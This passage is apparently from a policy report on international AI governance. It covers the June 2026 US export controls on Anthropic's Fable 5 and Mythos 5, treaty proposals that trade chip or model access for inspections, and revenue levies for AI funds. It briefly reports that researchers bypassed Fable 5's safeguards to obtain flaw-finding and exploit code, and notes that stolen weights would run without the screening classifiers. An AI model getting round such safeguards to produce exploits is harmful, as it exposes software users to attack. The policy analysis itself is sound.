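The US government had a real danger to consider. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, a more powerful version of the method might have given any subscriber the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

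Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) questions the order's legal basis but accepts that the public record supports the concern about foreign military intelligence. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official calling the controls "a last resort" after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. City AM reports that officials first wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models entirely while officials assessed the risk, and that they were not trying to single out Britain or Europe.

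Officials could not have known that Friday how far the method would go. Stopping access and restoring it after tests is a defensible response to a threat like this.

The evidence was weaker than the order implied. Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, and several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it also says that CAISI's researchers tested its safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

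The order was also poorly matched to the danger. As IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* points out, it applied by nationality, so it covered a French defender but not an American criminal. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control office, told Congress that it had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

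The September request had a separate aim, to give American defenders a head start. Any government would want to protect its own networks first. But a hospital in Leeds runs much of the same software as one in Ohio, so allies may remain exposed to a newly discovered flaw without knowing it while Americans repair it.

### What a developer's promise is worth

Anthropic had offered ENISA access less than two weeks before the order and objected publicly when it had to withdraw the models. Its willingness to provide access did not prevent the cut-off, because a government can override a developer's promise, just as it can override a vaccine maker's contract with WHO.

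Careful legal advice would not have helped customers much either. The export-control office had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export, and companies relied on them. Lutnick's letter treated remote access to a model as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this "a considerable stretch", because a user never sees the model's weights or source code. An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, well before a court was likely to rule.

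The customers who lost access had done nothing wrong, which is the worst part for a state considering inspections in return for access. Their access depended on a dispute between Anthropic and the US government, which had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" earlier that year. Kessler later said that companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's process. A foreign government has no part in that process but could lose access again because of how it goes.

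### Making access harder to withdraw

Because the US government intervened, a guarantee would have to come from it as well as from the developer. A treaty could forbid the government to cut off foreign partners while comparable American users kept the model, but still let it suspend a dangerous model for everyone. For the first two weeks in June, this rule would have placed almost no constraint on the United States, because Americans lost the models too. But it would have ruled out restoring Mythos 5 to American organisations alone, and it would end the practice of giving them the newest version first.

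Under such a treaty, the United States would lose its head start on repairs, and a spy inside a partner agency would get the model as early as the defenders did. A president could also leave the treaty, as the United States left the Iran deal in 2018. A law limiting the export-control office's powers would be harder to discard. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that until Congress acts, the government can suspend developers' flagship products with little warning.

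A notice period would be simpler. The June controls lasted 18 days, so 30 days' notice would have outlasted the dispute. But if the danger is real, a month's notice also gives an attacker time to collect exploits or train another model on the model's answers. The parties could reserve notice for a short list of verified defenders, such as ENISA and national cyber agencies, and let the developer cut off everyone else immediately. Anthropic would already know who the listed users were, so it could keep serving them even if it couldn't check other users' nationality. Some risk would remain, because an attacker might have broken into a listed agency.

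Local deployment offers less legal protection than it seems. Lutnick's order covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it might well have applied to a copy of a model in Frankfurt. The operator could have ignored the order, but would have risked American penalties and probably the loss of access to every later model.

Local copies are also harder to protect. Many of Fable 5's safeguards are outside the model itself. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests, and Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. After the Amazon report, it trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. A local operator would need to install such updates quickly and share its records with Anthropic, which would reduce the independence it wanted. Each extra site is also another place where the weights could be stolen, and anyone who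 stole Fable 5's weights could run the model without the classifiers.

Under an escrow arrangement, a neutral custodian would hold a copy of the weights and release it to the recipient only if the provider broke its promise. The recipient would need enough chips and engineers to run the model, and the custodian would need each new version. The US government would probably have to license the deposit in advance, because handing over weights is more clearly an export than answering a user's questions.

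The custodian would be an obvious target for spies, though splitting the decryption key among several holders would make theft harder. A release would also be irreversible. An escrow that opened ten days after the June order would have permanently handed over Mythos 5 because of a dispute that ended eight days later. Requiring a cut-off to last six months or more before the escrow opened would be safer, but the weights would be worth less by then.

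Governments can use several suppliers without Washington's permission. ENISA, for example, already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, when it received Mythos 5. Having several suppliers helps if one company fails or raises its prices. It would have helped less in June, when OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the US government's request. To protect themselves against an American order, governments need a supplier outside the United States, open-weight models, or a joint programme with other countries.

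Each additional supplier may see sensitive code and its unfixed flaws, so more companies, and perhaps their governments, could leak or exploit them. The backup model may also have weaker safeguards. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises customers to check their data-handling rules and validation procedures before switching, but these checks are difficult during an attack.

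For an oversight agreement, equal treatment and notice for verified defenders look like the best terms, because neither puts model weights in a new location. An older model held locally would be a sensible backup. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, so the security risk of a local copy should fall as it ages.

The agreement could also let a recipient suspend on-site inspections while its access was cut off, though it would still report incidents. Other members would see less of what the recipient was doing at a tense moment, but the United States would have a reason to restore access quickly.

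## Proposed AI agreements that pair access with obligations

The US government alone set the terms of its chip deals and of the June 2026 cut-off. Since 2023, researchers have proposed agreements in which many governments would set the terms together, and countries that complied would get chips, models or money.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested a Frontier AI Collaborative, a public-private partnership that would buy or develop advanced models and supply them to countries with little access. It also raised a more speculative idea, that countries could be offered membership in return for accepting stricter regulation or limits on military AI. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an organisation to certify countries' AI regulation, with trade limits on countries without a certificate.

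Two proposals relied on the lead that the United States and its allies had in chips. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed that these countries regulate frontier AI, share its benefits, and keep advanced chips from states that would not join them. Under the Secure Chips Agreement proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), members would export large numbers of advanced chips only to countries that passed an international agency's checks.

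*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes much further. It would stop the development of more capable general models but let members keep using existing ones. MIRI's researchers believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, could wipe out humanity if developers build it with anything like current methods.

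*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, December 2025) offers a set of possible mechanisms rather than a single agreement. It combines sharing AI's economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading. It therefore includes safety in its definition of benefit sharing, whereas O'Keefe treats safety and benefit sharing as separate commitments that support each other.

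Stauffacher (2026) treats Ho and colleagues' speculative idea as a requirement, arguing in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, that no binding regime will win broad support unless it also provides access. The plan has three layers: binding rules for a few extreme risks, voluntary cooperation on testing and incident reports, and national control over everything else.

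| Proposal | What members do | What they receive | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Accept common AI rules, perhaps including military limits | Models from a shared partnership | Possibly a separate standards body | Possible loss of access |
| Trager and colleagues | Regulate civilian AI and limit trade with uncertified states | Access to members' markets, and help with monitoring | An organisation that checks governments | Loss of certificate and trade |
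| O'Keefe | Regulate dangerous models and keep chips from non-members | Model access, computing capacity, training or cash | Inspectors, other members and national intelligence services | Expulsion and loss of frontier chips and software |
| Belfield | Meet an agency's safety standards and track chips | Permission to import advanced chips | The agency, remotely at first and later on site | No advanced chips until the country complies |
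| MIRI | Stop large training runs and some research, and open chip clusters to monitoring | Chips, existing models and shared computing | Inspectors and national intelligence services | Sanctions, then sabotage or seizure of hardware |
| Stauffacher | Accept binding rules on extreme risks | Open models, help adapting them, and regional computing | A UN scientific panel reviews the threshold, but the plan names no inspectors | No stated penalty |

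### A certificate for each country

Trager and colleagues describe an organisation that would certify countries. Its member governments would agree on minimum standards for models that could endanger the public. To get a certificate, a country would write these standards into law and appoint a regulator, and the organisation would check both the law and how well the country enforced it. The country's own regulator would deal with companies, but if it lacked the staff, it could ask the organisation to monitor them instead.

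Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Trager and colleagues suggest that, after some notice, countries should have to adopt these bans to be certified. Punishing a rule-breaker normally takes joint action, and each government would rather leave the cost to others. With the bans already in every member's law, governments would have to act together to avoid imposing them. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, GovAI's summary of the plan, suggests that a few major countries could start and others could join later.

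The import ban would be hard to apply, as members of the ozone treaty found with goods made using CFCs. Trager and colleagues note that supply chains can make AI products nearly impossible for a regulator to understand unless it can rely on other countries' standards. MIRI later suggested banning AI services from non-members, which is more practical because a government can identify a foreign chatbot much more easily than a shirt whose designer used one.

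A certificate would also be weaker evidence of safety than its name suggests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposed treaties, cites a 2024 statement by Britain's AI Security Institute that tests could not yet certify a system as safe. Ghana's certificate would show that it had a working regulator, which is useful, but not that the models the regulator approved were harmless.

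Ghana mostly gets the right to keep trading. Trager and colleagues also want the organisation, or another one, to share safe AI technology, but they rely on market access for enforcement. Making that access depend on a certificate is closer to a threat than a benefit for a country that already buys foreign AI without one.

### Chips for countries that pass inspection

Belfield would pair the Secure Chips Agreement with an International AI Agency that would set standards, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. Unlike the certifying organisation, the agency would check companies and data centres as well as governments. A country that failed would lose access to new chips, but could correct the problem and apply again.

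This threat works because chips are hard to stockpile. Each new generation is much better than the last, so a country that broke the rules would soon fall behind even if it kept the chips it had. Few suppliers would need to cooperate. Belfield notes that each sensitive item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have three or fewer. The controls would cover only about one in 400,000 chips made, so they would not affect most of the electronics trade.

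The agreement would develop in stages. Members would first create a chip register, which could start with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. They would then make each holder responsible for where its chips went, with random audits, and require security features on new chips. They would refuse chips to countries outside the agency only in the last stage.

Shared chips could include a second processor that needs a regularly renewed digital certificate, without which the chip would slow down or stop. This would partly address O'Keefe's concern that a country could accept shared chips or model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. O'Keefe wants benefits that are valuable to recipients but do little damage if a recipient defects. Chips that need a certificate fit that description, unlike copies of model weights.

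The certificate would also make a chip in Kazakhstan almost as easy to cut off as a hosted model. After June 2026, few governments would want Washington alone to have that power. Belfield lists control by several parties as another possible feature, and requiring several governments to approve a shutdown seems like the minimum a buyer should ask for.

Under O'Keefe's proposal, recipients could choose subsidised models, help adapting those models to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training or cash, in addition to the right to buy chips. O'Keefe wants recipients to say which benefits would make the agreement attractive, because nuclear benefit sharing disappointed many developing countries and China may offer help with fewer conditions. O'Keefe doesn't specify amounts or settle how the benefits would be funded.

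Belfield acknowledges that critics may see the chip agreement, like the nuclear treaty, as unfairly dividing countries into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not. Gulf states that buy many chips but have little regulation might especially resent it. Belfield replies that the United States already restricts access to chips and will probably continue to, and that the agreement would at least give excluded countries a way to regain access.

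That is a good answer for China, which already faced strict controls in 2024, but a weaker one for Brazil, whose buyers did not need a licence at the time. The US turned to separate deals in 2025, so a government might also hope to get chips without submitting to an international agency.

### Keeping existing AI while stopping the next models

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require the most of its members. Besides the training limits, it would ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. Members would have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a monitored facility. They could still run existing models and develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

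*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has more detailed procedures. A government would have 120 days to find its large chip clusters and move them into declared facilities. Before a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, it would have to send the international agency the training code and an estimate of the computation. If the agency did not respond or ask for more time within 30 days, the run could go ahead.

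These rules would apply to countries that pose very little risk today. Suppose a Ghanaian university had three servers with eight H100s each. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, the 24 chips would need more than three years to reach the 10²⁴ ceiling. The university would still have to move the chips to a declared facility and admit inspectors.

The draft justifies inspecting small clusters on the grounds that algorithms improve, citing an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10²², which the university's chips could perform in 15 days. But the agreement is also supposed to stop the research behind these improvements, so the inspections Ghana would help pay for are mainly a safeguard in case that ban fails.

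MIRI accepts that monitoring would cost small countries more relative to their economies. It proposes that the United States, China and other early members do most of the expensive groundwork, and that richer members share costs and provide technical help. Lighter rules for countries with very few chips would also help, but these countries should still have to declare their chips, because the original exemption for small quantities of nuclear material left inspectors with too little information.

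In return, members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work. A copy of an existing model would also hold its value for longer under a halt, because nobody could train a better one. Suppliers would still have leverage because chips wear out and need replacing.

The companion treaty's financial terms are less generous. Members would have to contribute to the agency's regular budget on a scale based on the UN's, but contributions for training and beneficial uses of AI would be voluntary. The same arrangement left the nuclear agency's technical cooperation fund small and often short of its target.

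### Sharing a dangerous capability

The models that would be most valuable to share may also be the most dangerous. Ho and colleagues identify this problem with their proposed Collaborative, which might use advanced AI to repair software flaws or detect disinformation. A model good enough to do this could also help an attacker. They suggest restricting the movement of model weights and excluding countries likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes. Membership could also require participation in a governance regime.

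MIRI's offer of existing models has become riskier since 2025, because those models now include Mythos 5, which can exploit software flaws. The draft agreement warns that once a model can cause catastrophic harm in ordinary use, governments must control its use as well as its training. If a halt began now, some existing models would probably have to be offered only as monitored services or left out.

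Stauffacher's proposal avoids part of the problem by relying on open models, which countries would adapt to local languages, health services and farming instead of training their own frontier models. The paper's example is Apertus, a Swiss model released with its weights, data and training methods. Development banks would help pay for such models.

Sharing open models such as Apertus is probably the cheapest way to help many countries, but it would secure very little oversight because a government that rejected the binding rules could download them anyway. Regional computing centres would be better suited to a trade because their owners could limit use to countries that joined, while open models stayed available to everyone.

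Shared centres would have to be secure. Stauffacher reports that attacks on Gulf data centres in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries not involved in the fighting. Spreading computing across regions would reduce this danger but create more sites to protect. Dennis and colleagues expect a full benefit-sharing scheme to combine inputs, model access and money, with different organisations leading each part. A combination seems right here too, since a country unable to protect a powerful model could receive cash or a hosted service instead.

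### Pressure on countries that stay out

All the chip-based plans pressure countries to join, because several suppliers would simultaneously refuse to sell to those that don't. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that AI is already developing amid unequal power, and that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences who benefits. An offer of access from either country can be hard to refuse, even if the recipient dislikes the terms.

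Under MIRI's proposed agreement, non-members would face trade restrictions and possibly sanctions and visa bans. If a country seemed to be moving towards superintelligence, even one that had never signed, members could use cyberattacks and seize, disable or, in extreme cases, destroy its hardware. A member could leave, but it would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its chip clusters and other relevant assets.

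MIRI justifies coercion on the grounds that one uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger everyone, wherever it was built. Letting countries opt out makes little sense to a government that agrees, but a government that doubts the danger will see powerful states threatening force to protect their lead. The argument for coercion therefore depends on governments agreeing about the risk, which they do not yet do.

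MIRI points to North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can respond to a country that seeks dangerous technology, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. If a single failure would be catastrophic, as MIRI believes, the agreement would need a much better record. Voluntary cooperation would be worth large concessions, since a country that wants to stay in the agreement gives inspectors far more information than one preparing for an attack.

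### What the leading states would owe

The nuclear treaty's promise of disarmament was open-ended, so other governments have good reason to ask what an AI agreement would require of the United States and China. Several of these plans place only weak obligations on the two countries.

Trager and colleagues excluded AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes from their proposal. They expected serious dangers to appear first in private companies, and thought civilian rules could prepare the way for military ones. The exclusion makes an agreement easier to reach, but a country could accept foreign checks on its AI regulation while the leading states ran secret projects that outsiders could not examine.

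O'Keefe sees a similar weakness in *Chips for Peace*. Governments may be lenient with their most important companies, and may be even less willing to regulate AI they develop themselves. The essay suggests formal procedures to restrain powerful members from acting alone on export controls, but does not settle how to make those members obey the safety rules.

Belfield's plan puts most of the daily burden on leading states, because it focuses on five to ten of the largest companies. Its penalty, cutting off chips, would hurt Ghana or Saudi Arabia but would be hard to use against the United States, which designs most advanced AI chips. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory withhold manufacturing or equipment from American companies, but both depend heavily on their relationship with Washington. An agreement needs a different penalty for the United States, such as losing access to members'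 markets.

Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies eventually train frontier models through a joint project. That could be safer and more legitimate than leaving training to one country or a few companies. But a country outside the project would accept inspections while a small group kept the right to build the most powerful models.

MIRI's plan is hardest to criticise on this point because its training ceiling would apply to the United States and China, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* accepts that the United States would give up its technological lead. Less-capable states would lose far fewer projects than those two countries.

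Countries such as Ghana would have little say over enforcement, however. The agreement's executive council would begin with only the United States and China, so each would help judge its own conduct. The draft's rationale is that this reflects where power lies and that fewer decision-makers could change the rules faster. Under the draft, the two countries are also expected to watch each other with their own intelligence services, while Ghana would mostly have to trust them.

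The companion treaty to If Anyone Builds It would instead create a council with 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for countries elected by region. Each member would have one vote, and a majority could order a surprise inspection. The ten elected members could therefore approve an inspection of an American data centre even if all five permanent members opposed it. That would give smaller states real power, but Washington and Beijing might refuse to sign because of it.

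Stauffacher would instead apply the binding rules only to the most powerful systems, with the same obligations for American, Chinese, European and open models. The proposal follows banking regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on extra rules for banks whose failure could endanger the whole financial system and left most other banking rules to each country. The threshold for AI systems would be 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP of training computation, together with capabilities well beyond those of earlier systems.

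This puts the main burden where the largest training runs are, but equal rules have little effect if nobody can enforce them. The paper proposes that a UN scientific panel review the threshold, but doesn't say who would inspect a data centre or what would happen if its owner broke the rules. Belfield's agency or the 15-seat council could take on these roles.

Scholefield and colleagues found proposals to start regulation at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Stauffacher's range is higher, which would exempt nearly all less-capable states but could miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently.

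One compromise would be to inspect the largest American and Chinese data centres first. Other members would declare their chips from the beginning but admit inspectors only after the agency had confirmed its access to those sites. This would delay checks on places where a company might hide a training run, but less-capable states would have some evidence of the leading states' compliance before opening their own facilities.

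### What governments have said

France came close to proposing an agreement of this kind before it hosted the AI Action Summit in 2025. Belfield reports that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit's preparation, called for three initiatives that a French commission had recommended: a €500 million fund for public-interest AI, a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing in developing countries, and a World AI Organization to set binding standards. Belfield describes them as separate initiatives and does not say that countries would have to accept the standards to receive the money.

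Governments discussed access and obligations mostly on separate occasions in 2026. The G7 took up "trusted partner" access in June, and the Paris declaration covered incident reporting in November. Countries have also joined American-led arrangements that offer cooperation on AI. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) notes that Israel and Qatar joined one of these, a supply-chain group, within 48 hours of each other in January. This suggests that cooperation on AI can attract governments with serious political differences, though joining such a group is much easier than accepting inspectors.

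Stauffacher proposes negotiating access and safety obligations together in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where countries outside these smaller groups would have a voice. By the paper's count, based on a 2024 UN report, 118 countries belonged to none of the major international AI governance initiatives.

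## Sharing AI revenues: levies, funds and the United Nations talks

An agreement could also offer countries money in return for accepting oversight. Unlike access to a model, money can't be used directly to find flaws in software. A fund can pay it in stages, as the ozone fund does, and if a country turns inspectors away, the fund can stop paying without shutting down a hospital's AI system. Dennis and colleagues point out that recipients may also value money more than chips or models of the same price, because they can spend it on anything.

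A government could turn money into AI capability by buying chips, although a chip register should record the purchase. A bigger limitation is that money buys only what suppliers are willing to sell. A larger budget, for example, would not have got the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 in June 2026. The Group of 77 (2026), the main bloc of developing countries at the United Nations, also wants more than the means to buy foreign technology. It expects the next divide to be over the capacity to develop, govern and adapt AI.

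The main possible sources of funding are a share of profits promised by AI companies, a public body's shareholdings in those companies, taxes on them, and contributions from government budgets.

### A pledge that depends on enormous profits

The Windfall Clause, the pledge to donate part of any enormous future profits, measures those profits against the whole world economy. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggested a schedule that works like income tax:

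| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in that band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2,412 billion and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion:

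$24.12 billion + $464 billion = $488.12 billion

World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so payments would begin at a profit of about $120 billion. A company that made a $200 billion profit would owe 1% of the $80 billion above that threshold, or $800 million. A developer that was losing money would owe nothing, whatever its revenue. Some leading developers were reportedly still losing money when Dennis and colleagues wrote.

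Companies can afford to sign because they will probably never have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed a 1% chance of profits as large as those in their example. After discounting for the long wait, they estimated the pledge's expected cost at about $650 million, around 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They think this low expected cost also makes the pledge compatible with American managers' duty to shareholders, since courts judge a gift by what managers could expect when they promised it. Facebook's 2005 share options for Mark Zuckerberg were reasonable pay on this test, although they eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax.

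The pledge's low expected cost also makes it a poor way to buy inspections. A promise expected to cost $650 million is worth about $650 million in total to its potential recipients. Split among the roughly 130 low- and middle-income countries, that is a one-off payment of $5 million each, and few governments would open their data centres to foreign inspectors for that amount.

Companies may also change their minds. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, which capped its investors' returns and reserved anything above the cap for its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap in 2025, when it restructured to attract more investment. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies could escape a pledge through contractual loopholes or accounting, and they concede that a tax might be better overall. They still argue for the pledge because it needs only the companies' consent and its proceeds could cross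 borders more easily than tax revenue.

### Shares held for other countries

A public body that held AI shares and paid out the dividends would be what Dennis and colleagues call a multilateral version of an "AI Growth Bond". Its shares would gain value as AI companies did, so it would have the most to pay out when AI was disrupting other countries' economies most.

Someone still has to pay for the shares, and fast-growing companies often pay no dividends for years. Shares would also give recipients a financial interest in the companies they were supposed to help oversee, so a government that relied on AI dividends would have a reason to vote against a training limit that reduced them. A levy on revenue creates the same conflict, but fixed contributions, like those to the ozone fund, avoid it.

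### What a 0.1% levy would raise

A levy on revenue would bring in money much sooner than a pledge on profits. A rate of 0.1%, which the Cali Fund also uses, makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025. UN Secretary-General Guterres said in February 2026 that $3 billion was less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single technology company (UN News, 2026), which implies that the company takes in more than $300 billion a year.

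| Who pays | Annual revenue | A 0.1% levy raises | Equal share for each of 130 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $13 billion | $13 million | $100,000 |
| One very large technology company | $300 billion | $300 million | $2.3 million |
| Five companies of that size | $1.5 trillion | $1.5 billion | $11.5 million |

The larger sums depend on basing the charge on everything a company sells, including advertising and online shopping. Technology companies would probably object, as drug companies do to the Cali Fund.

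The cost of oversight is harder to estimate. If each country spends $1 million on ten staff, some software and a yearly audit to run a chip register, the total for all 130 countries is $130 million. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards work costs more than €150 million a year, and adding a chip inspectorate of the same size would bring the total to roughly $300 million. Software is unlikely to change this total much. The US State Department expects to award three grants of $1 million to $50 million each for its planned Silicon Highway, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

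On these assumptions, a 0.1% levy on one very large company would pay for the whole system, while the same levy on OpenAI would cover about a twentieth of it. Paying for compliance looks affordable, even though the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, and inspecting every cluster of more than 16 chips, as the draft superintelligence treaty proposes, would cost far more.

Paying governments enough to want to join would be harder, and the money would appeal most to the countries with the least to inspect. With five companies contributing, about $1.2 billion a year would remain after costs, or $9 million per country. That would buy around 300 H100s at 2025 prices. It might interest Sierra Leone, but it would not interest Saudi Arabia, where one company has permission to import up to 35,000 newer chips.

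A levy also needs a government to collect it. According to a UN scientific panel cited by Tanner and colleagues, the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Laws in those two countries could cover most of the industry, but a levy that excluded the United States would miss the largest part of it.

Importing countries could instead tax AI sales in their own markets. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest India as a champion for poorer countries because it is the largest open market for technology companies and was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025. But the United States has fought such taxes, and Canada abandoned its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A government that can collect the money itself also doesn't need to accept inspectors in return for it.

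### The proposed Global Fund for AI

Guterres set out the most developed plan for a common fund, the Global Fund for AI, in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion, mostly from governments and philanthropies. It would help countries with almost no AI capacity obtain some computing power, data, models and trained staff, and write a national AI strategy. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

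Guterres also looked for money beyond ordinary aid, suggesting that large technology platforms could donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. The idea is modelled on a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. This comparison makes the proposal look stronger than it is, because France and other governments collect the airline charge by law, while the platforms would be free to give nothing.

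Bonds could make the money available sooner. For vaccines, donor governments sign binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds against them so that the vaccine alliance Gavi can spend the money at once. This arrangement nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. An oversight agreement could also use binding pledges, which would reassure recipients. But spending the money early would leave less to withhold later, as with the ozone fund's payments to China.

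Creditors could also cancel a country's debts if it spent an equivalent sum on AI. They could do this in instalments, as the country met agreed milestones.

The Global Fund for AI could also pay by results. Guterres cites the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002 and ties payments to targets. For AI, the targets would be steps such as setting up a basic computing system or training a certain number of people. They would not require a country to report incidents, register its chips or admit inspectors. Adding a working incident-reporting office to the targets would be a small change that made part of the fund a payment for oversight.

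### Money announced and money delivered

None of this has produced a working fund yet. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* lists its financing milestone as completed because Guterres submitted the report on options that the UN had requested. In February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, he named a target of $3 billion. In July he was still promising to present recommendations for the fund soon, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. By then, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated training and research centres for a UN-supported network, which is real help but doesn't provide cash.

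In *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact*, Narayanan and Danish (2026) urged the UN to build on the momentum of the New Delhi summit in its own talks. Those talks, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, opened in Geneva on 6 July with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs concluded that sustained investment was essential, but their areas of agreement listed in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* do not specify an amount or a donor.

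The largest promises are for Africa. A 2025 summit resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund for the continent. Guterres mentions this fund in his report and then warns that several recent announcements had no clear source of money. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched a separate scheme, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, in February 2026. UNDP (2026) describes a visit to the bank in October to move the initiative "from launch to delivery", and Whitehead (2026), in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*, reports that work will begin in five countries.

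The sums that governments have approved tend to be far smaller. Dennis and colleagues report that the US export-credit agency authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI.

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Its provisional headquarters are also in Shanghai. At the same conference, China's planning agency released a collection of successful AI projects from more than 20 countries and an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing and security. Tanner and colleagues mention no fund among these results.

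The published terms of these schemes don't make help depend on safety obligations. The Bridgetown Call to Action, issued by an AI safety summit in Barbados in November 2026, came closest to linking the two. It urged governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries, according to Xinhua. But it offered donors nothing specific in return.

### How the blocs connect money and safety

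Before the Geneva talks, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This difference should make it easier to trade one for the other, since a trade needs two sides that want different things. But governments themselves would have to accept the inspections and provide most of the money.

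The Group of 77 came closest to linking the two. Uruguay, speaking for the group and China, said that principles such as transparency and human oversight "must be accompanied by concrete support" so that all countries can implement them. It also called for financing to become an integral part of AI governance. Under this approach, rich countries would help first and poorer ones would then apply the principles. In the statement, the group doesn't offer to accept inspections in return for funding, and it insists on respect for national sovereignty and "policy space". A chip register paid for by the fund would fit this position better than payments to countries for admitting foreign inspectors.

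The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) likewise treats AI as a development issue and calls for benefit sharing. It warns that developing countries may come to depend on foreign systems trained on their own national data. The use of their data gives these countries a moral claim to a share of the proceeds, but, as with gene sequences, they have little leverage once the data has been released.

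China supports capacity-building through the UN and objects to political conditions. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, said countries had a right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"* (2026). The remark was clearly aimed at the United States. His objection may not extend to conditions that apply equally to every supplier's customers, and China hasn't had to say whether it would accept those.

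The United States rejects the forum as well as the link. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* recounts that it opposed the Dialogue before it began. In New Delhi, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that "we totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). He offered other countries help to build national AI on American technology, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). The United States does attach security conditions to its chips, so it accepts conditions in principle but wants to set them itself.

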